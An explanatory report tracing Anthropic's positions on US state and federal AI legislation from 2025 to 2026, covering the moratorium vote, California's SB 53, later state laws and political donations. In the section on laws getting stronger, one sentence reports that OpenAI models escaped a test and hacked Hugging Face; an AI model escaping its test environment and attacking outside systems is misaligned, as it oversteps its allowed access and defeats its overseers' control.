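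Anthropic gave the details on 7 July, six days after the Senate vote, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The rules would cover only the largest developers, perhaps those with $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Each would publish a plan for assessing and reducing the risk that its models would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or would cause harm by acting on their own against their developers' intentions. Each developer would also certify that it was following its plan, and publish a system card with each new model summarising the tests, their results and the safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower protections would cover employees who reported the lie.

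Anthropic acknowledged that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing something like this, so the law would mainly stop those four from quitting later. That is useful because companies under commercial pressure do drop voluntary promises. But Anthropic's list of core requirements included neither outside audits nor the liability after a catastrophe that it had offered California a year before. It argued that rigid government standards would do more harm than good because methods of testing models go out of date within months.

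If such a standard had also replaced state laws, it would have set a low ceiling on what states could require. New York's legislature had already passed a bill that required testing and enforced it through liability. A federal law like the one Anthropic proposed could have overridden that bill and left only the duty to publish. Anthropic's proposal was far better than the moratorium, but it might have been worse for safety than no action by Congress. The company seems to have changed its position since then. In June 2026 it told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal framework that included independent testing, according to TechChannel News' *Anthropic warns against overriding state AI laws without robust federal rules*.

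### How the moratorium failed

Anthropic had begun lobbying before the essay appeared. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Albergotti (2025) reported on 30 May in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the company was urging members of Congress to vote against the preemption measure. White House staff were angry, and at a recent meeting officials had complained about Anthropic's lobbying and its hiring of people from the Biden administration. Anthropic declined to comment. Its position was hurting its relations with the White House at a time when most of its rivals were trying to get closer to the administration.

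Anthropic's conduct before May was more ambiguous. When the White House asked for advice on AI policy early in 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google each requested some form of preemption, and Anthropic did not mention it in its submission. But Anthropic was still a member of TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, and TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. An online critic has also alleged that in December 2024 Jack Clark urged Obernolte to support preemption. The allegation is hard to assess without knowing what Clark said or what Obernolte already thought, and a House task force that Obernolte co-chaired raised the idea that same month.

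The moratorium met broad opposition. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against it, according to KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. In late June, 17 Republican governors asked the leaders of Congress to remove it, CIO Dive reported. More than 140 civil society groups also opposed it, as did labour unions, faith organisations and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to lawmakers, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station.

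Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to preserve her state's laws protecting children and musicians, was the most important senator at the end. Over the last weekend of June she negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, if they did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Opponents pointed out that this condition could undo the exemptions. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts that Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole clause.

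The contest was closer than the final margin suggests. Republicans held 53 seats, and an amendment fails on a tie, so deleting the clause would take four Republican votes even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus supported it. On the last evening, after Blackburn had backed out, the reporter Diego Areas Munhoz counted three likely Republican opponents of the clause, and Cruz told him that "the night is young". Opponents also feared that if the clause was deleted, the majority leader, John Thune, would restore it in a final package of amendments.

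Support for the clause then collapsed. Its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it once it was clearly going to lose, and even Cruz voted to delete it. The only vote against deletion came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was opposing every amendment on principle. The Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50 with the vice president's vote, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. With so narrow a margin, Republican leaders risked losing the bill if they antagonised even a few of their own members over AI.

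Journalists who reconstructed the moratorium's defeat gave conservatives most of the credit. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of campaigning by Republican governors, think tanks and activists. One of them, Mike Davis, said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. Trump never said anything specific about the moratorium, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). The Associated Press says some tech companies opposed the moratorium but does not name them. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists the groups that defeated it, and Anthropic is not among them.

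Opponents of the moratorium used Amodei's essay. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes it ninth, between the legal website Just Security and Public Citizen. Amodei was modest about his role in a statement that Anthropic published in October 2025, writing that "many other organizations" had also opposed the moratorium. He had a reason to play down the fight, because he was trying to show how much he and the administration agreed on, but his description fits the other accounts.

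### The defence bill and the executive order

The White House tried again in November. David Sacks, its AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led a push to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025), they particularly wanted to head off new rules in New York and California. This time Trump publicly urged Congress to act. State lawmakers and attorneys general again objected. MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) reported one letter, and the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced another.

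On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2025) listed Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the companies that had argued for a federal standard overriding state rules. It did not list Anthropic, but Anthropic's view of this attempt is unclear from the public record. The company's position in June is a poor guide to that view, because some of the November drafts would have replaced state laws with a narrow set of federal standards. In his October statement, Amodei had said that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. This is consistent with either supporting a good enough draft or opposing a weak one.

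Two days after Scalise's concession, Amodei was in Washington to meet administration officials and senators from both parties. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* reported that they were to discuss AI policy and export controls, but it did not report what he said about state laws.

A week later, on 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president can't cancel state laws by decree, so the order relied on lawsuits and funding cuts. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with listed laws would lose part of their remaining money from the broadband programme that Cruz had used.

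Trump also wanted a law, and told two advisers to draft a national framework that would override conflicting state rules. It was to leave in place otherwise lawful state laws on child safety and states' own use of AI, and most rules about data centres. Those exemptions removed some of the issues that had united the opposition in June, but they did not protect laws about catastrophic risk.

Transparency laws were especially at risk. The commerce secretary's list had to include any state law that might force AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. California's SB 53 was due to take effect three weeks later. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This was close to what Amodei had asked for in June, but Trump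 wanted a "minimally burdensome" policy, and a federal standard written with that aim could easily have required less than SB 53.

Eight days after the order, Anthropic published *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which explained how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic repeated that it had long wanted a federal framework and defended its endorsement of the California law. It was publicly supporting a law the administration might soon challenge, though it had to comply with that law in any case.

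Trump set deadlines of 10 January 2026 for the task force and 11 March for the list of state laws, but none for the draft legislation. In June he was still pressing Congress to override state AI laws.

### Anthropic's share of the credit

How much state law the Senate vote protected depends on what would otherwise have passed. The House's original ban would have blocked both SB 53 and the RAISE Act until 2035, but it had little chance in the Senate because, without a link to federal money, it would probably have broken the Byrd Rule and needed 60 votes. The version that came close to passing applied only to states that took the new federal money. California could have refused the money and kept its power to regulate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are all based there. That version would probably have done the most harm to poorer states, and to laws on issues such as deepfakes and rents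 rather than catastrophes.

Those losses would have been serious, and the moratorium could have hurt frontier safety indirectly. Newsom had already vetoed one safety bill, and a federal moratorium would have given him a respectable reason to veto the next. Congress might also have followed a partial ban with a complete one. But the usual claim that the vote saved the states' power to regulate frontier AI for a decade fits the House's version of the moratorium much better than the Senate's.

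Anthropic probably had little effect on the result. The deciding votes belonged to Republicans, who were hearing from their own governors, attorneys general and voters, and from activists who distrusted big technology companies. A San Francisco AI company at odds with the Trump White House was unlikely to have moved them. Albergotti doubted at the time that Anthropic's lobbying in Congress would make much difference, because the measure already faced major obstacles there and in the courts.

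Anthropic might have had more influence on Democrats. Opponents of the moratorium needed all the Democratic votes and told Obsolete that they were working hard to get them. Prominent Democrats had sided with the industry against SB 1047 in 2024. A leading developer's opposition to the moratorium made it harder to argue that the whole industry needed one. Such influence is plausible, but no published account names a senator whom Anthropic persuaded.

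The defence bill offers a rough comparison. Preemption failed again in December against much the same coalition of state officials, even though Trump openly supported it and there was no sign of a prominent campaign by Anthropic. This suggests that the coalition was strong enough without the company. But a defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, whereas the moratorium needed only a simple majority, and Anthropic may also have lobbied privately in the autumn. Still, if Anthropic had stayed silent in June, the Senate would most likely have removed the moratorium anyway, perhaps by a narrower margin.

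If Anthropic cut the moratorium's chance of passing by one or two percentage points, that was a real benefit, and the company still deserves some credit for pursuing it despite some harm to itself. That harm should also be weighed against the benefit. Albergotti thought the best chance to shape federal policy lay in influencing the White House's executive orders, and Anthropic had lost much of its goodwill there over a vote that others would probably have won without it. When Trump turned to an executive order in December, the company was still trying to repair the relationship.

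## SB 53 and the stronger state laws that followed, 2025–2026

California's SB 53, one of the laws that Trump's December 2025 order put at risk, is the first serious candidate for an offset in Anthropic's policy record. Unlike SB 1047, it became law, and Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Massachusetts may go further. Whether these laws make up for any acceleration Anthropic caused depends on how much they require beyond what companies already did, and on how many of them would exist without Anthropic.

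### What SB 53 requires

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 began 2025 as a narrower bill. On 9 July he expanded it into a transparency measure, and his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the new provisions to a working group of experts that Newsom had convened. The group recommended what it called a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose enough for public bodies to check their claims.

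The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in SB 1047. The strictest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Longterm Wiki. An earlier draft set the revenue cutoff at $100 million. Smaller developers that reach the computing threshold mainly have to publish a brief transparency report and report serious incidents.

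A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose any involvement of outside evaluators. Developers must normally send the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models every three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The firm adds that they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks.

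Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone could imminently die or be seriously hurt. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

SB 53 leaves out most of what made SB 1047 contentious. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) lists the ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models, the compulsory audits and the regulatory board among the omissions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also lists the kill switch requirement and the duties on companies that sell computing power.

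SB 53 closely resembles the proposals in Anthropic's July 2024 letter. Each company writes its own plan, the state punishes companies that lie about their plans or break them, and developers have 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had asked. But SB 53 lacks the special liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had proposed to make companies write good plans. It therefore does little about weak plans, a problem with transparency laws that Anthropic had pointed out to Newsom in 2024.

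### An endorsement five days before the vote

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, two months after Wiener expanded it. It was the first major technology company to back the bill, and this time it called for passage without hedging. The legislature gave final approval on 13 September, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, called Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 a big win for Wiener and said it might help persuade Newsom. It reported that legislators had narrowed the bill the week before and that large business and technology groups still opposed it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also opposed it.

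Anthropic's endorsement came too late to shape the text, but Amodei says the company had shaped it earlier. In his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技 translated, he rejects the charge that Anthropic settled for a watered-down law. He says the company had written a stronger draft, which became one of the inputs to the bill, and that the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would not oppose it. He does not name that company or say what the stronger draft contained.

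When Wiener amended SB 53 in July, Anthropic was publicly asking for less than he was, though it may well have asked for more in private. Two days earlier, it had published its own transparency framework, which it offered as a model for both state and federal law. CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier AI and found that this framework was one of the two lightest, along with the voluntary promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic's was also the only one of the nine without security measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

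The removal of mandatory outside audits fits Amodei's account of a forced compromise better. Wiener's July text required large developers to hire an outside auditor, but the legislature cut that requirement before the final vote. The law requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. If the bill needed the other company's neutrality to pass, dropping the audits could have been one of the concessions that secured it. But Anthropic did not ask for the requirement to be restored when it endorsed the bill. It named three things to improve later: the computing threshold, which might miss some powerful models; the amount of detail developers give about their tests; and regulators' ability to update the rules.

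Amodei also says Anthropic made clear at the time that SB 53 was only a beginning. In its endorsement, Anthropic did say that California should build on the law. By December 2025, though, it was asking Congress for a national law "enshrining these practices" through "flexible, lightweight requirements". In public, at least, Anthropic next sought the same rules nationwide, and it did not propose compulsory testing until June 2026.

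SB 53 offers some support for Amodei's theory about why SB 1047 failed. Newsom objected in 2024 that a law aimed only at the largest models would give the public false security, yet he signed SB 53, which is also aimed only at the largest models. Evidently that objection was not decisive, and it probably mattered more that the new law would cost the industry little to comply with. But Newsom also had the backing of his own working group by then, so one large company's neutrality may not have been what changed his mind.

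Some law of this kind was likely even without Anthropic's support. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three state bills on frontier models that were converging on transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. Anthropic's support probably raised SB 53's chances and made it easier for Newsom to sign, but it is hard to believe that the bill would probably have failed without it.

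### Did the law change anything?

Critics of SB 53 usually say that it made companies do what they were already doing. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. Stanford Law School's analysis concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Anthropic partly agreed, saying in its endorsement that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Developers that already publish the required information in their system cards don't need a new document.

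Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework on 19 December 2025, before any other major AI company had explained how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI systems; and loss of human control. It sorts models into tiers by their capability in each area and explains how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said that much of this had grown out of the responsible scaling policy it had followed since 2023.

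Anthropic now has two safety documents. The compliance framework is its legal commitment to California. The responsible scaling policy remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. Separating them is sensible because a company that risked a fine for every ambition it wrote down would write down fewer. But Anthropic decides which promises go into which document, so it can keep its most demanding ones in the voluntary policy, where regulators can't enforce them.

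Anthropic argued that under SB 53, companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly" when models get more capable or competition intensifies. "Quietly" is accurate, because a developer may still weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement is useful because a company that has to explain such a change in public may decide against it, but it is much weaker than a ban.

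The reporting duties are newer than the documents, because no state law before 2026 required a developer to tell the government about a dangerous incident or about the risks of a model it used only inside the company. The duty to report on internal models matters more as companies use unreleased models to speed up their own research, as METR found Anthropic doing. The reports are confidential, so they can help the public only if officials read them and know how to respond.

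SB 53 also gave employees some protection. In 2024, Anthropic had wanted whistleblower protection to cover only reports of false statements and breaches of a company's plan. SB 53 also protects reports of specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, even if the company has followed its plan, and Anthropic praised this in its endorsement. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a danger has to rely on older, more general laws.

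Brookings defends SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into commitments the state can monitor and enforce. That is a fair description, and the benefit is largest for companies that had promised least. For Anthropic and the rivals that already followed similar practices, the law mainly guards against backsliding. Critics are right that it required little new safety work from the leading developers, but they tend to undervalue the information the state now receives.

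### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. An early version required developers to hire outside evaluators, which met "fierce opposition", according to CSIS. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, as SB 53 does. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, stricter than California's 15 days, but it has no whistleblower protections. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

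Anthropic did little to help the stronger version of the bill. In June 2025, Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position on it, but he complained that it was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored it, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the law in December, after Hochul had negotiated a weaker version and no longer needed persuading.

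New York also fits poorly with the idea that a modest law opens the way for stronger ones. Ziosi says that SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, but New York's legislature had passed a more demanding bill before California adopted SB 53, and the final law was closer to California's than that bill had been. CSIS attributes the removal of the audits to opposition rather than to SB 53. Still, a governor who wanted a milder law could point to the one that the AI industry's home state had just adopted.

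Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the auditor mainly checks whether a developer is following its own safety guidelines and making the disclosures the law requires. A developer that faithfully follows a weak plan would therefore pass.

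Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in bringing about the Illinois law, which he calls the strongest in the country. He gives no details of what the company did, so the claim rests on his word. It is the most valuable claim in his account of the states because he says Anthropic helped add a real duty to the law. In August 2026, however, OpenAI said it wanted other states to adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. If OpenAI had been as comfortable with the audits before they passed, Illinois might not have needed Anthropic's help to get them. But OpenAI made its statement after the governor had signed the bill, and it was arguing against something tougher.

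### The split over Massachusetts

The tougher measure was a section of an economic development bill that the Massachusetts Senate passed on 24 July 2026. Leading developers would have to undergo an independent review of the catastrophic risks from their frontier models at least every 120 days. Reviewers would look for risks of disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. They would assess the danger themselves rather than check whether the developer had followed its own guidelines. Their findings would be public, but the bill would not let the state use them to halt AI development. The bill also includes a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

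Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He meant this as a criticism of the Massachusetts reviews, but in his analogy the Illinois audit would not find a dangerous engine. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks legislators fear. Ryan describes no power to hold back a release, so a delay would have to come from the work of the reviews or from a company's choice to wait for them.

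Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that its support put the company at odds with both of its main rivals. This position is the hardest of Anthropic's positions on state laws to explain as self-interest. Outsiders would write reviews of its models, and customers could read the results three times a year, which demands much more of Anthropic than publishing documents it already writes.

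The bill may not pass. On 8 July the Massachusetts House voted 148 to 2 for a version without the AI provisions. Governor Maura Healey, who has been trying to attract AI companies to the state, had not included them in her original proposal either. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July and that it dies if they do not finish by 5 January 2027. In early December one negotiator, the chair of the House budget committee, said that legislators might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation, but his Senate counterpart was optimistic.

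There is also little evidence of how much Anthropic has contributed beyond its endorsement. A photograph accompanying *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Barry Finegold, the state senator who sponsored the AI provisions, speaking at an Axios event in October on a stage that carried Anthropic's logo. This suggests that Finegold and Anthropic were on good terms, but not that Anthropic wrote or rescued any part of the bill.

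### Four more states, and California again

Amodei's post says that the passage of SB 53 let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He gives no bill numbers and does not say what the bills required or what happened to them. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, includes bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts but none from the other four states Amodei names. *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by AEI, a conservative think tank, discusses three enacted laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Neither comparison contradicts Amodei, because he says only that Anthropic worked for the bills. But a bill can't offset anything unless it becomes law, and nobody can tell whether these bills were stronger than SB 53 without knowing what they said.

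California began to revise its own law on 7 December 2026. Two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, are co-sponsoring Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's new bill, AB 1, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the bill as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". It would lower the computing threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, and treat AI that improves itself without human help as a catastrophic risk. A companion bill, SB 27, would go further and limit the pace of development.

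On the day AB 1 was introduced, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would support embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic's response to the bill will soon show whether that support extends to California legislation.

| Measure | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 | Anthropic's position | Evidence of its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports within 15 days, reports on internal use, whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 | Endorsed five days before final passage | Early public endorsement; Amodei says a stronger draft fed into the bill |
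| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect January 2027 | Critical in June 2025, welcomed the signed law | No sign that it helped; its criticism may have helped opponents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework and a yearly independent audit | Signed; audits start in 2028 | Supported | Amodei claims a key role, without details |
| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Independent risk review every 120 days and a yearly audit | In negotiation until 5 January | Strongly supported, against OpenAI and Google | Public endorsement; shared event with the sponsor |
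| California AB 1 | Embedded evaluators, stronger enforcement, lower threshold | Introduced 7 December | Amodei supports embedded evaluators in general | Others sponsored it |
| Bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana | Not specified by Amodei | Not specified by Amodei | Amodei says it pushed for them | Amodei's word only |

### Are the laws getting stronger?

The successive measures mostly get stronger. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe their precautions, Illinois also requires them to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow those precautions, and Massachusetts would require an assessment of whether the precautions are good enough. New York is the exception, since it requires faster incident reports than California but does not protect whistleblowers.

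The progress looks smaller when compared with SB 1047. That bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, two years before Illinois will. None of the three enacted laws has a ban similar to SB 1047's on releasing a model that carries an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS found that through June 2026 the strictest approaches had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Anthropic's preference for modest bills therefore looks realistic, though the company's own reluctance was part of that political climate until 2026.

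Events have also pushed legislators towards stronger rules. In August 2026, Constantin reported that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53 a year earlier, had asked California to strengthen it after some of OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If incidents like this make stricter laws likely whatever Anthropic does, it can take credit only for getting them passed sooner or making them better.

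SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but outsiders can't yet judge how well the state enforces it. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general do not have to publish their yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until 2027. Ziosi's November report, one of whose contributors has since joined Anthropic, was still advising California on which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. It said the state would need better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53, is co-sponsoring AB 1, which suggests he wants more power than the present law gives him.

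## Political spending, the charge of regulatory capture and the break with the White House, 2025–2026

Anthropic's support for state AI laws set it against very wealthy opponents. Both sides spent heavily in the 2026 elections to get friendly candidates into Congress, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates they help.

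### Two networks of donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on punishing candidates who wanted stricter rules and rewarding possible allies in both parties. Such a campaign can also influence legislators it never targets, because those who have watched a colleague lose may decide not to regulate AI.

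In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that opposes federal attempts to cancel state AI laws and has its own super PACs, one for each party. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that both were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any election. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026), however, had described the first gift as money to back candidates. It mentioned that the group was supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, for governor of Tennessee.

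The restriction matters less than it seems. If a group has $20 million from other donors and needs half of it for education, a restricted gift that covers the education frees that $10 million for campaigns. In the December 2026 post reported by 华尔街见闻, Amodei said that Anthropic had funded a counterweight to Leading the Future, a description that doesn't fit a purely educational grant well.

Smaller sums went directly into campaigns. In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on any race, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic also set up a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, in April, funded by employees, who can each give up to $5,000 a year. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it would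 donate to both parties.

How much of Public First's work depended on Anthropic is hard to say. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given nothing since its first $20 million, so about three-quarters of the money had come from elsewhere. But Anthropic gave early, and an early gift from a well-known company can attract other donors. The gifts were also small for a company of Anthropic's size, which took in $40 million about every five hours in the third quarter of 2026.

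### Where the money met

The two networks fought hardest over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th District. By mid-February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June primary, Stan reports, the totals were more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total for the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, and found that it made up two-fifths of the two networks' spending on primaries.

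Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without gaining an ally. For the same reason, a Bores win would have gained Public First little on AI policy, beyond showing other legislators that somebody would defend them. Showing them that may have been worth the money, but Public First failed to do so despite outspending its opponents by nearly two to one.

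After June the industry largely avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

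AI super PACs in both camps spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, whichever camp had backed them. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the result to voters' anger about data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but they seem to have been due mostly to voters' own views rather than to super PAC spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

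If Anthropic's political donations have done any good, it is most likely by countering Leading the Future's efforts to frighten legislators. Several states continued to pass or consider stronger bills in 2026, but nobody has shown that legislators in those states would have backed down without the donations.

### Sacks's accusation

By October 2025, opponents of regulation had been saying for months that Anthropic wanted strict rules for its own benefit. That month, Anthropic's Jack Clark described AI in a post on X as a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied on 14 October that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Gizmodo also quotes him as saying that the company was "principally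 responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

The charge of regulatory capture has a respectable theory behind it. Complying with any rule has fixed costs, such as lawyers, auditors and paperwork, which a large company can spread over more revenue. An incumbent may therefore gain from a costly rule if it costs competitors more. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argued that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other well-funded companies that could afford to comply. A version of the charge also comes from the left. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

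Amodei answered Sacks a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. Much of it listed ways Anthropic was helping the administration. The company had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, offered Claude to federal agencies for $1, had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and had put former Trump officials on an advisory council. In response to the charge of regulatory capture, he pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us".

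Fortune (2025) reported that Reid Hoffman, a prominent technology investor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". His firm had invested in the company, so he had a financial interest in its success.

Sacks had a political reason to blame the states' safety laws on one San Francisco company, and he gave Anthropic more credit for them than it had earned. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Clark was criticizing it, and Wiener had introduced SB 1047 months before Anthropic sent its amendments. If Anthropic had been "principally responsible" for the laws, as Sacks claimed, its advocacy would easily have passed the test of additionality.

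### Start-ups, large rivals and open models

The charge of regulatory capture is weakest on start-ups, the point Sacks pressed hardest. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* describes a hypothetical ten-person company overwhelmed by compliance rules that Anthropic can easily afford. SB 53 doesn't apply to a company like that, because it does not train models with 10²⁶ operations. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he wrote in August 2026 that the law "completely" exempted companies below the revenue line. Smaller developers that reach the computing threshold still have a few light duties, but very few small companies could afford to train such a model.

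His argument about customers proves less, because it applies only to start-ups that build products on Claude. Those start-ups pay Anthropic, which would be foolish to hurt them, but Anthropic has no commercial reason to protect a competitor that trains its own large model.

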